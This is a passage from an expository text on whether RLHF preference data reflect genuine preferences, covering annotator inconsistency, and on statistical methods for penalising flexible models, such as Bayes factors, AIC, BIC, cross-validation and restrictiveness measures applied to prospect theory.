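In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave almost unrelated answers. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude, and think that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that preference data contain many non-attitudes. They searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI responses, for cases where the same annotator had rated identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases and sorted them into four kinds.

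| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Example of one annotator's ratings | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment put together on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's message | 4 |
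| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though not yet a settled one | 63 and 85 for agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 1 |

The counts don't show how common each kind is, because Ghafouri and colleagues looked only at inconsistent answers. They also relied on their own view of what people could plausibly care about when they sorted these answers. They classed all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, largely because they could not think of a preference anyone might have about such exchanges.

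They propose three main diagnostics. Temporal consistency is how often an annotator gives the same answer to the same item at different times, and a low value suggests non-attitudes. Framing consistency is how often the annotator gives the same answer when only the item's wording changes, and a low value suggests constructed preferences. Order consistency is how often the annotator picks the same response after the two responses swap places, and a low value suggests that the annotator is taking shortcuts.

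They tested framing on data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words, and an annotator's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a rewording of it. Differences of more than 30 points occurred in 24% of cases for the reactor prompts but only 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs.

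Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent annotators affect the final labels. They repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority verdict on whether it was harmful. They report that filtering out the less consistent annotators flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, 17 labels flip when only the more consistent half votes, and 11 flip when only the less consistent half does. The 18.6% appears to combine both counts. Filtering out the less consistent half flips only 17 of 150 labels, or 11%. Some of those flips may not be due to inconsistency, because removing a random half of the annotators would also flip some close verdicts.

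### Weak preferences or none

Someone who picks A over B 75% of the time may simply have a weak preference. A random utility model describes this person well, and under Bradley–Terry A's score is 1.1 higher than B's. The model even predicts how often they will contradict themselves. If a person picks A with probability $p$ each time, two independent answers agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

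which is 62.5% for $p$ = 75%. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this account of many constructed preferences. But they object that a random utility model does not separate weak preferences from non-attitudes, or from answers that depend on wording and order.

A retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate noisy preferences from random answers. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI responses after three days and chose the same response 68% of the time. Leaving aside ties, this would happen if people picked their preferred response 80% of the time in every comparison, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. It would also happen if they had a fixed answer in 36% of comparisons and tossed a coin in the other 64%, because 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. Every answer carries some information about preferences in the first case, but almost two thirds carry none in the second.

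Distinguishing the two explanations would take a fourth round of answers, since both imply that the first three agree 52% of the time. Across four rounds, answers should split two against two in 15% of comparisons if everyone has weak preferences, and in 24% if people have a mixture of fixed answers and coin tosses.

Annotators seem to have some idea of which of their answers are reliable. In the same retest, they repeated 73.9% of the choices they had called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better", although with so few comparisons the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that in HelpSteer3, a larger dataset, stronger stated preferences were better predictors of which response another annotator would pick. The answers therefore can't all be random, but a mixture of firm preferences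 and random answers could produce the same pattern.

Some annotators give very stable answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were, then rated some pairs again after a long delay and in reversed order. Every second rating was within one point of the first on a five-point scale. But annotators agreed only weakly with each other about similarity of meaning, scoring 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They may have had different ideas of what counts as similar. No consistency check can detect this problem because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every one.

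### Blaming bad data and discarding good data

Sometimes the labels are wrong. In UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, the language model GPT-4, rather than people, scored the responses and wrote critiques of them. While browsing the examples, Argilla, which makes data-labelling software, noticed that some responses with top scores were poor and that their critiques were very negative. The cause was a scoring bug, and according to Wu, correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. Argilla had good grounds to reject the labels, regardless of what any reward model predicted, because the critiques contradicted them.

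Explaining disagreement as noise can also remove evidence that a model of preferences is wrong. The original release of HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, left out items on which annotators strongly disagreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, restored those items and examined why annotators disagreed in HelpSteer2 and a second dataset. Over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt, while errors in the responses played a part in 14% of cases in one dataset and 24% in the other. If a developer drops such items as noise, a model that gives each response a single score will fit the remaining data better, because the disagreements it couldn't fit have been removed.

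Ghafouri and colleagues' consistency filter may remove some of the annotators who read most carefully. It measures how much an annotator's ratings vary within a theme, such as harm to children, compared with random sets of the same annotator's ratings. Li and colleagues wrote prompts to cover many levels of harm, so one theme can contain both mild and severe requests. An annotator who rates the mild ones 10 and the severe ones 90 may look inconsistent, while one who rates everything in the theme 80 looks consistent. Annotators who scored as less consistent gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, which could mean that they answered carelessly or that they recognized the mild prompts as mild.

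Using a reward model to choose the data is riskier still. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes dropping every pair whose label a separately trained reward model contradicted, and language models trained on the rest did better on most benchmarks. This may be good engineering, but if a developer then used the remaining pairs to test the reward model's assumptions, the filtering would partly guarantee a good fit.

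When people's answers contradict a programmed reward, the answers may still be the better guide to what they prefer. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that 60% and 55% of people's answers contradicted the programmed reward in two simulated tasks in which a robot hand manipulates a pen, and attributes this to noise in the labels. But random answers would contradict the reward only half the time. With enough labels, a rate of 60% would suggest that people were judging something else, such as how natural the movement looked.

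### Checks that do not depend on the model's fit

To tell the two uses apart, a researcher needs evidence about the answers that doesn't depend on whether they fit the preference model, such as whether annotators answer a repeated question the same way. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes using repeated questions to assess annotators, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 others in between. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to identify only the least consistent annotators. With 20 repeats, the standard error of one person's agreement rate is about 11 percentage points, so a researcher couldn't reliably distinguish someone who tosses a coin from someone who repeats their own answer 68% of the time.

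How annotators read is another source of evidence. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread the text, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two responses. Going back and forth may mean the choice was hard rather than careless, so it is not a reason to discard the answer. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement due to mistakes or unclear instructions from disagreement due to people's beliefs and experiences. Researchers can also make the instructions clearer, which should reduce the first kind and leave most of the second.

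The excuse can also yield predictions. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 74% of the time, although Bradley–Terry requires 84.5% for the last pair given the first two. A defender of the model says that half the answers were coin tosses. The attentive answers would then favour A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, so Bradley–Terry would require them to favour A over C 98.8% of the time. Mixing these with an equal number of coin tosses gives 70%, 70% and 74%, which matches the data.

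It also implies that annotators will pick gibberish a quarter of the time if the researcher adds pairs in which one response is gibberish. If they pick it only 2% of the time, the excuse fails and the comparisons count against Bradley–Terry. If they do pick it a quarter of the time, and a few people make most of these choices, then dropping those people should move the three rates towards 90%, 90% and 98.8%. The researcher has to choose the gibberish pairs and the rule for dropping people before looking at the three rates, and apply the rule to everyone. If A had beaten C only 65% of the time, the excuse would have failed without any extra pairs, because coin tosses spread evenly over the three comparisons can't bring that rate below 70%.

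## How cognitive modelling penalizes flexible models

Assuming that annotators answer some share of questions by coin toss adds one parameter to the Bradley–Terry model. The extended model can always fit a dataset at least as well as the original, because setting that share to zero recovers the original. A better fit alone is therefore not evidence that annotators are careless. Psychologists who model memory, perception and choice face the same problem, and they have several ways to weigh a model's fit against its flexibility, which is the range of possible data it can fit by adjusting its parameters.

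### What a good fit leaves out

*Model Comparison*, a textbook chapter by Farrell and Lewandowsky (2018), describes a 1976 paper by "Sue Do Nihm", a joke about curve fitting. The paper announced a polynomial law of sensation, in which the perceived strength of a stimulus is a polynomial function of its physical intensity. The law fits every experiment perfectly, because a polynomial with as many coefficients as there are data points can pass through all of them. But in the chapter's example, where the law is fitted to noisy data from a simple rising curve, the polynomial swings wildly between the data points.

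Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, argued that psychologists often made the same mistake in earnest. A good fit does not show how many results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, or how likely other results were. One of their examples is a graph of two measurements, where the theory allows a certain region and the data are a point with error bars. They draw it four ways, pairing a narrow or wide region with short or long error bars. The point always lies inside the region, but it strongly supports the theory only when the region is narrow and the error bars are short. If the region is wide, most other results would have fitted too. If the error bars are long, the true values may lie outside the region.

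Roberts and Pashler also claimed that no theory supported mainly by good fits seemed to have led to demonstrable progress. Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe replied in 2002 that developing a theory should begin with good fits, though not end with them. The two positions are fairly close, since a theory that can't fit the data has a problem even if it rules out many possible results. In *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (2022), Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers object that Roberts and Pashler don't consider competing theories. A result that is improbable under one theory may be even more improbable under every alternative.

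### Two models of ten choices

Suppose a person chooses ten times between two options, and the researcher knows which is better. In the fixed model, the person takes the better option with probability 0.8 each time. The free model allows any probability from 0 to 1.

If the person takes the better option eight times, the fixed model gives that result a probability of 30.2%, and so does the free model with its parameter set to 0.8. If the person takes it five times, the fixed model gives a probability of 2.6%, while the free model gives 24.6% with its parameter set to 0.5. The free model's best fit is always at least as good as the fixed model's.

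The Bayes factor compares average fits instead of best fits. It is the ratio of the probabilities that two models give to the data,

$$\text{BF} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid M_1)}{P(\text{data} \mid M_2)}, \qquad P(\text{data} \mid M) = \int P(\text{data} \mid \theta, M)\, p(\theta \mid M)\, d\theta,$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters and $p(\theta \mid M)$ is the prior, which states how plausible each setting was before the data came in. With a uniform prior, the free model gives each of the eleven possible results, from zero to ten, the same probability of 1/11, or 9.1%. Eight better choices therefore favour the fixed model by 30.2/9.1 ≈ 3.3. Five favour the free model by 9.1/2.6 ≈ 3.4. On a conventional scale, factors between 3 and 10 count as moderate evidence.

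The Bayes factor penalizes a flexible model only for spreading its probability over results that did not occur. Van Dongen and colleagues illustrate the advantage of a specific prediction with an imaginary trial of two treatments for post-traumatic stress. A vague hypothesis puts treatment A's success rate below 50% and treatment B's above 50%. A specific one puts them at 20–30% and 70–80%. Each hypothesis is compared with a model that allows any pair of rates. When the data agree perfectly with both hypotheses, the specific one gets a Bayes factor of 4.4 from four patients per treatment, while the vague one gets only 3.9 from twenty. The vague hypothesis covers a quarter of all possible pairs of rates, so its Bayes factor could never exceed 4. The specific hypothesis also loses support much faster when the results depart from its predictions.

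### Counting parameters

The integral in the Bayes factor is often hard to calculate, and researchers may not want to choose a prior. Two common substitutes need only the model's best fit and the number of its free parameters, $k$:

$$\text{AIC} = -2\ln L + 2k, \qquad \text{BIC} = -2\ln L + k \ln n.$$

$L$ is the probability of the data at the best parameter values, $n$ is the number of observations, and lower scores are better. The first term is called the deviance.

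The Akaike information criterion (AIC) estimates how well the fitted model would predict new data from the same source. Fitting a parameter adapts it to noise in the sample. With enough data, this lowers the deviance on the sample by about 1 on average and raises it on new data by about 1, so AIC adds 2 per parameter to correct for the difference. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates the average fit in the Bayes factor. As data accumulate, the range of parameter values that fit well shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the average falls with it. BIC therefore adds $\ln n$ per parameter, which is more than AIC adds when there are at least eight observations.

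AIC and BIC can favour different models of real people's choices. Farrell and Lewandowsky analysed an experiment in which 30 people each made 180 choices between gambles. They used prospect theory, in which a parameter λ sets how much more a loss counts than an equal gain, and a Boltzmann choice rule. Fitting λ separately for each person, instead of fixing it at 1, lowered the total deviance by 76.1. AIC adds a penalty of 2 for each of the 30 extra parameters, or 60 in total, so it favours fitting λ. BIC adds ln 180 ≈ 5.2 for each, or 156 in total, so it favours fixing λ at 1.

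A likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether 30 useless parameters would improve the fit this much by chance, led to the same conclusion as AIC. But the improvement was significant for only nine people, and six of those nine seemed to weigh gains more heavily than losses. One person with a λ above 6 accounted for most of the difference between the average λ and 1. "People are loss averse" was therefore a poor summary of the result, but neither criterion would have shown this.

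### Equal counts, unequal flexibility

Counting parameters misses some kinds of flexibility. Farrell and Lewandowsky credit the psychologists In Jae Myung and Mark Pitt with identifying three sources of it: the number of parameters, the way the equation combines them, and the range of values they may take. In Boltzmann rationality, for example, extending the range of β to negative values adds no parameter, but it lets the model fit someone who takes the worse option 90% of the time.

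To illustrate the effect of the equation, Farrell and Lewandowsky cite studies, including one by Pitt and Myung, of how people combine what they see and hear. Someone watches a face pronounce a syllable while listening to a recording that may not match, and reports whether the syllable was "da". In a simple version of the linear integration model, the chance of answering "da" is the average of the support from the face, $v$, and from the sound, $a$, each between 0 and 1. The fuzzy logical model of perception combines the same two numbers differently:

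$$P_{\text{linear}} = \frac{v + a}{2}, \qquad P_{\text{fuzzy}} = \frac{va}{va + (1-v)(1-a)}.$$

With two faces and two sounds, each model has four parameters for four response rates, so AIC and BIC would penalize both equally. Under the linear model, changing the face can shift the answers by at most 50 percentage points. The fuzzy model has no such limit, because it multiplies the odds from the two sources, much as Bradley–Terry multiplies odds along a chain of comparisons. It can exactly match any three of the four rates that are strictly between 0 and 100%. The linear model can do so only half the time if the three rates are drawn uniformly at random.

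Minimum description length takes the form of the equation into account. The idea is that a good model lets a researcher describe the data in a shorter message, and one version of it scores a model by

$$\frac{P(x \mid \hat\theta(x))}{\sum_y P(y \mid \hat\theta(y))}.$$

The numerator is the probability of the actual data $x$ at the parameter values that fit them best. The denominator is the sum of the same quantity over every dataset $y$ the experiment could have produced, with the model refitted to each. For ten choices, this sum is 1 for the fixed model and 4.66 for the free one. A model that could fit each of the eleven possible results perfectly would have a sum of 11.

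Psychologists call a model's ability to fit diverse data its fitting propensity. In *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, Bonifay, Cai and colleagues describe how ignoring it may have misled researchers studying the "p-factor" theory, which holds that one general factor contributes to all mental disorders. Hundreds of studies have supported the theory, mostly by showing that a bifactor model, with one general factor and several specific ones, fits data on symptoms well. But a bifactor model can fit very different patterns of data, including implausible ones. Researchers took the repeated good fit as replication, although the estimated links between symptoms and factors varied a lot from study to study.

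Researchers dispute how much of this flexibility comes from the model's form. Bader and Moshagen fitted common factor models to three million random datasets and attributed the differences in fit mostly to the number of parameters. Bonifay and colleagues object that those models had different numbers of parameters. They compared models with equal numbers to isolate the effect of form.

### Predicting the choices left out

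Cross-validation measures how much flexibility worsens a model's predictions, without using a formula. The researcher fits a model to some of the data and scores its predictions of the rest. In one simulation, Farrell and Lewandowsky generated many sets of 20 points from a cubic curve with added noise. They fitted polynomials of different orders to 18 points at a time and predicted the other two. Higher orders always fitted the 18 points better, but the error on the other two was lowest at about the third order, the true order.

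The researcher can leave out one of the ten choices at a time and predict it from the other nine. If the person took the better option eight times, the free model estimates the probability of taking it as 7/9 when the missing choice was the better option and 8/9 when it was the worse one. Leaving out a choice always shifts the estimate slightly away from that choice, so the fixed model predicts better.

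The table shows which model each method favours, and by what factor, for three possible results. The factors for AIC and BIC come from converting their differences to the scale of a Bayes factor.

| Method | Better option 8 times | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit, no penalty | Tie | Free, 9.3 | Free, 9.3 |
| AIC | Fixed, 2.7 | Free, 3.4 | Free, 3.4 |
| BIC | Fixed, 3.2 | Free, 2.9 | Free, 2.9 |
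| Minimum description length | Fixed, 4.7 | Free, 2.0 | Free, 2.0 |
| Cross-validation | Fixed, 4.1 | Free, 2.9 | Free, 9.3 |
| Bayes factor with uniform prior | Fixed, 3.3 | Free, 3.4 | Fixed, 1.2 |

The methods give different results when the person takes the better option every time. Most of them score the free model higher because its parameter can move to 100%. The Bayes factor gives it no such advantage, because the uniform prior gave no special weight to people who hardly ever err. Cross-validation favors the free model most here, but a single later mistake would contradict the fitted model completely.

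### The prior becomes part of the theory

A researcher could object that the free model is too permissive, since a Boltzmann chooser never favours the worse option. If she restricts the probability of a better choice to between 0.5 and 1 and keeps the prior uniform over that range, eight better choices out of ten give a Bayes factor of only 1.7 for the fixed model, down from 3.3. If she instead puts a uniform prior on β from 0 to 100, for options whose values differ by 1, the free model allows almost the same probabilities, yet the Bayes factor rises to 49. Although this prior is uniform, 95% of it lies above β = 5, where the person errs less than 1% of the time.

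She could discover this before collecting data by drawing values of β from the prior and simulating people with them. About 97% of the simulated people would take the better option all ten times. *Comment on Modelling in Cognitive Science* recommends such prior predictive checks for cognitive models and advises caution when evaluating such models with general statistical tools.

Using software defaults doesn't avoid the problem. *Prior Sensitivity of Null Hypothesis Bayesian Testing* reports that Bayes factors with the recommended default settings are usually biased for or against the null hypothesis. *Null hypothesis testing, estimation, and prediction* (2025) describes a paradox in which a popular default Bayes factor supports a model with an effect, even though that model generates much less reasonable data than the null model does.

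Some psychologists welcome this sensitivity. Michael Lee and Wolf Vanpaemel argue that researchers often know something about plausible parameter values and should put that knowledge in the prior. The Psychonomic Society's *We often know more than we think* summarizes their view that an informative prior narrows a model's predictions and so makes it more falsifiable. A model that then passes the test deserves more credit. This is a good argument when the prior comes from earlier evidence. For a model of values, it means that "people are Boltzmann rational" is an incomplete theory until someone says roughly how large β is.

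### The best model on the list may be false

These methods only rank the models a researcher has thought of. Suppose the person took the better option in the first five choices and the worse one in the last five. The Bayes factor favours the free model by 3.4, as it would for any other order of these choices, because both models ignore order. A third model could have the person take the better option up to some point and the worse one afterwards, with all eleven switching points equally likely. It gives this exact sequence a probability of 1 in 11, which is 252 times the free model's 1 in 2,772. If the researcher invented the third model after seeing the sequence, the factor of 252 would exaggerate the evidence, since she could have invented a rule for many other sequences too.

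Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, therefore warn against including rival models that have no real chance of succeeding. Their example, a choice between two slot machines, includes models of participants who press buttons at random, apply the Boltzmann rule to the rewards they have learned to expect, tend to repeat earlier choices, or combine learning with repetition. They advise simulating each model before the experiment to check that the models produce distinguishable behaviour in the task.

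No experiment can separate models that make identical predictions. Wixted and Mickes (2010), in *Useful scientific theories are useful*, discuss an example from memory research. In signal detection models, each test item evokes some strength of memory, and people call the item familiar if that strength exceeds a threshold. The strengths might follow a bell curve in one model and, in another, the very lopsided distribution produced by exponentiating every value on that curve. Exponentiating preserves the order of the values, so if the thresholds are exponentiated too, every response stays the same and the two models fit the data equally well.

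The same holds for the ordinary explanation of Nora's spending and its negation. If their priors mirror each other as well, the Bayes factor is exactly 1 after any number of observations. A prior that favours simpler explanations might separate them, but Armstrong and Mindermann's objections apply to it.

### Was failure plausible?

Vanpaemel (2020) argues in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior* that penalties for flexibility don't answer Roberts and Pashler's third question, about how likely other outcomes were. A measure of flexibility shows that a bad fit was possible, but a test is strong only if a bad fit was also plausible.

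Vanpaemel's alternative compares two ranges of results. The first comes from the theory, whose prior and equations together give each possible result a probability. The researcher counts the most probable results, up to a total probability of, say, 95%, as the theory's core predictions. The second, which he calls a data prior, covers the results that are plausible before anyone has seen the data. The test is strong only if some plausible results fall outside the core predictions.

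The fixed model's core predictions are six to ten better choices out of ten, which together have a probability of 97%, so it excludes six of the eleven possible results. If earlier experiments with similar options always found between six and ten, none of the excluded results was plausible, and a success would give the model little support. If the options are unfamiliar and earlier results ranged from three to ten, three, four and five were plausible, and the model could well have failed. The model is equally flexible in both cases. The free model's core predictions include every result, so it can't be strongly tested in either case.

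In tests of whether shoppers maximize utility, Bronars's random shoppers reflect only which purchases were possible. The shuffled records that Cherchye and colleagues used are closer to a data prior, because they resemble what each shopper might plausibly have bought.

Van Dongen and colleagues accept much of this but find Vanpaemel's account incomplete because it does not say how many plausible results a theory must exclude. They also think a result outside a theory's core predictions should not refute it unless a competitor does better. This is a fair objection to treating 95% as an automatic rule for rejection. But a researcher can still use the data prior when deciding whether an experiment is worth running, then use a Bayes factor to interpret the result. Someone who does not favour the theory could set the data prior.

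### Reward models with billions of parameters

AIC and BIC give absurd results for a whole reward model. On the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF, a model that treats every comparison as a coin toss has a deviance of about 223,000, and a perfect model has a deviance of zero. AIC adds a penalty of 4 billion for a network with 2 billion parameters, so the coin-toss model would score better than any reward model of that size, even a perfect one. The formula is unsuitable here because it assumes far more observations than parameters, and because many combinations of parameter values in a large network have the same effect.

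Parameter counts are also a poor guide to how well a network will generalize. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on pictures with randomly shuffled labels, and the networks memorized the labels. When trained on the correct labels, the same kinds of network also did well on new pictures. What a network learns depends on the training procedure as well as on what its equations can represent. Some computer scientists therefore measure the flexibility of the whole training procedure by the largest number of randomly labelled examples it can fit almost perfectly. A developer could measure this for a reward model by training it on shuffled preferences.

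Bayes factors are hard to apply because they would require an average over billions of parameters, and nobody has a theory of human values for judging which network weights are plausible. Minimum description length is also hard to apply, because it would require a sum over every possible set of answers to 160,800 comparisons. A practical version of it has the network predict each batch of comparisons before training on that batch, and adds up the prediction errors. A model scores well if it learns from few comparisons.

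Cross-validation works for models of any size, and developers routinely use it when they measure accuracy on comparisons left out of training. But the resulting score depends on the network, the choice rule and the annotators' reliability together. To test the choice rule separately, a developer can change it while keeping the network, the data and the training procedure the same, as Huang and colleagues did approximately when they compared Bradley–Terry with models that allow cyclic preferences. Even then, the rule that predicts choices better may not be the better account of what people want. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, the method that predicted best recovered almost none of the reward.

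The penalties are more useful for small models of the choice rule alone. Suppose people compare each pair of three responses 100 times, and A beats B 70 times, B beats C 70 times and A beats C 74 times. Giving each pair its own probability uses one more free parameter than Bradley–Terry and lowers the deviance by 2.9. The penalty for that parameter is 2 under AIC, which narrowly rejects Bradley–Terry, and ln 300 ≈ 5.7 under BIC, which keeps it. With 1,000 comparisons per pair and the same percentages, the deviance falls by 28.6, and both criteria reject Bradley–Terry.

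Vanpaemel's question also has a clear answer at this scale. If earlier data have established that A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, Bradley–Terry implies that A should beat C about 77 to 91 times in 100. A developer who thinks anything from 60 to 95 is plausible would have good reason to run the comparison, because more than half of those results would count against the model.

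## Measuring how much conceivable behaviour a theory excludes

Comparing A with C tests one prediction of Bradley–Terry against the results a developer finds plausible. Most theories of choice make many predictions at once, and for most of the equations economists use, nobody has worked out which data they could never fit. A researcher can estimate how much behaviour a theory excludes by simulating many sets of behaviour, fitting the theory to each and recording how badly it fits on average.

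### Fitting a theory to invented behaviour

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, call this average misfit the restrictiveness of a theory. The researcher first states the minimal conditions that any conceivable behaviour should meet, such as that people prefer more money to less. She then draws patterns of behaviour $f$ at random from all those that meet the conditions, and calculates

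$$r = \frac{E[d(M, f)]}{E[d(f_{\text{base}}, f)]}.$$

Here $d(M, f)$ is the distance between $f$ and the closest pattern that theory $M$ can produce, and $f_{\text{base}}$ is a simple baseline, such as choosing at random. If the theory can produce the baseline, $r$ lies between 0 and 1. A theory with $r = 0$ fits any conceivable behaviour, and one with $r = 1$ fits invented behaviour no better than the baseline does.

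Restrictiveness uses no real data, so the researcher also needs a measure of how well the theory predicts what people do. Completeness is the share of the predictable variation that the theory captures:

$$\kappa = \frac{e(f_{\text{base}}) - e(M)}{e(f_{\text{base}}) - e(f^*)},$$

where $e$ is the average prediction error on real data and $f^*$ is the best possible prediction. Even $f^*$ makes errors, because people facing the same choice differ.

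For a single choice between a better and a worse option, Boltzmann rationality allows the person to pick the better option 50% to 100% of the time. If conceivable behaviour is any frequency from 0 to 100%, the model fits half of the invented frequencies exactly. For the other half, its best fit is 50%, the same as the baseline of choosing at random. Its restrictiveness is therefore 0.5. Its completeness is 1 if real people pick the better option 80% of the time, and 0 if they pick it 40% of the time.

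Because restrictiveness uses distance, it can distinguish between theories that have the same Selten area. In an example from Fudenberg and colleagues, the data are two numbers between 0 and 1. One theory requires the second number to be higher than the first. Another divides all possible pairs into a fine grid and allows alternate cells. Each theory allows exactly half of the possible pairs, but the first has a restrictiveness of about 0.30 and the second only 0.02, because every pair is close to an allowed cell.

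### Prospect theory and the cognitive hierarchy

The main test case is cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992 as an account of how people value gambles. Suppose a gamble pays $H$ with probability $p$ and a smaller prize $L$ otherwise. The theory predicts the certainty equivalent $c$, the sure amount that a person values as much as the gamble:

$$c^\alpha = w(p)\, H^\alpha + (1 - w(p))\, L^\alpha, \qquad w(p) = \frac{\delta p^\gamma}{\delta p^\gamma + (1-p)^\gamma}.$$

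When α is below 1, each extra franc adds less value than the one before. When γ is below 1, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. δ raises or lowers the weight on the larger prize. With α = δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, a 5% chance counts as 19% and a 95% chance as 81%. A 95% chance of 20 francs is then worth 16.3 francs, although its expected value is 19 francs.

In an experiment published in 2010, 179 people in Zurich valued 25 gambles of this kind. An earlier version of the paper, *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020), reports mean squared errors for predicting their answers of 98.3 for expected value, 63.8 for prospect theory and 61.9 for the best possible prediction. Prospect theory therefore achieved 95% of the possible improvement over expected value (34.5 of 36.4 points).

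To find out how impressive this is, Fudenberg and colleagues invented valuations that had to lie between the gamble's two prizes and be higher for a gamble with better prizes or a higher chance of the larger one. Economists call the second condition dominance. They also tested disappointment aversion, a theory in which people dislike getting less than the gamble was worth to them and so underweight the better prize. Their second test used 466 games in which each player has three actions. The only limits on the invented behaviour were that players chose an action at least a third of the time if it was always the best one, and at most a third of the time if another action was always better.

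| Theory | Free parameters | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 3 | 0.28 | 95% |
| Disappointment aversion | 2 | 0.47 | 27% |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1 | 0.92 | 44% |
| Logit reply to a random opponent | 1 | 0.93 | 73% |
| Cognitive hierarchy with logit errors | 2 | 0.82 | 73% |

Prospect theory's success in predicting real valuations is less impressive because it also removes 72% of the baseline's error on invented ones. The cognitive hierarchy model, whose one parameter is the average number of steps ahead that players reason, removes 44% of the error on real play, much less than prospect theory removes on real valuations. But it removes only about 8% on invented play, so its success on real play is better evidence that it captures something about how people behave.

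The figures for games come from the 2020 version, which averaged the ratio of errors over the invented data sets instead of dividing one average by the other. The published version found almost the same restrictiveness for the two logit models, although one has an extra parameter. Counting parameters would therefore have been misleading for the logit models, and also for prospect theory, which is flexible with only three parameters.

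The logit reply in the table is Boltzmann rationality applied to known payoffs, for a player who expects the opponent to act at random. When the experimenter fixes the payoffs, it is among the most restrictive theories tested. If the researcher could choose the payoffs separately for every game, its restrictiveness would fall to zero.

### Taking the parameters from earlier studies

Economists who use prospect theory rarely think that all values of α, γ and δ are equally plausible. Many studies have estimated these parameters, and someone who knows those studies could predict the results of a new experiment without fitting any parameters. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) therefore treats a distribution over parameter values as part of the theory. To measure completeness, Einsiedler draws parameter values from this distribution, predicts the data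 with them and averages the errors over many draws.

Restrictiveness now has two parts. The first, $r_{\text{form}}$, measures how much conceivable behaviour the equations can't reproduce with any parameter values. The second, $r_{\text{prior}}$, measures how narrowly the parameter distribution concentrates on what the equations can produce. A distribution spread evenly over 5% of the possible predictions, for example, has $r_{\text{prior}} = 0.95$. Einsiedler combines them as

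$$r = 1 - (1 - r_{\text{form}})(1 - r_{\text{prior}}).$$

The table gives the results for the Zurich gambles. Expected utility is prospect theory with γ = δ = 1, which means people weigh probabilities correctly. The baseline is the midpoint between a gamble's two prizes.

| | Prospect theory | Expected utility | Disappointment aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictiveness of the equations | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
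| Restrictiveness of the literature's parameters | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Both combined | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Completeness, fitted parameters | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Completeness, literature's parameters | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Share of fitted completeness kept | 66% | 85% | 3% |

The equations exclude little conceivable behaviour, but the parameter distributions in the literature exclude most of the rest. The 3% figure for disappointment aversion is indistinguishable from zero.

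Much of prospect theory's account of people therefore lies in its parameter values. Einsiedler confirmed this by drawing the parameters evenly from their usual ranges. Completeness fell to −0.50 for prospect theory, −0.21 for expected utility and −0.83 for disappointment aversion, so all three predicted worse than the midpoint of the prizes. Prospect theory's equations predict very little about a new gamble unless someone also specifies that γ is well below 1 and α not far below 1.

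A narrow parameter distribution scores as highly restrictive whether or not it covers the right values, as disappointment aversion shows. The same people also put values on 25 gambles over losses. Prospect theory had a completeness of 0.98 with parameters fitted to those answers, but −0.29 with parameters from earlier studies of losses. The fitted α was about 1.4, while the literature's distribution put only about 2% of its weight above that. A researcher who looked only at the fitted theory would have seen two successes and missed the failed prediction.

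The parameter distribution can also describe how people differ. Einsiedler scored how well each theory reproduced the whole spread of answers to each gamble. The best-fitting distributions reached only 0.19 for expected utility and 0.53 for disappointment aversion, compared with 0.89 for prospect theory. The equations of the first two theories can't produce answers as varied as the participants' answers. A single average prediction would hide this fault, just as pooled comparisons can hide disagreement among annotators.

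### Who decides what is conceivable

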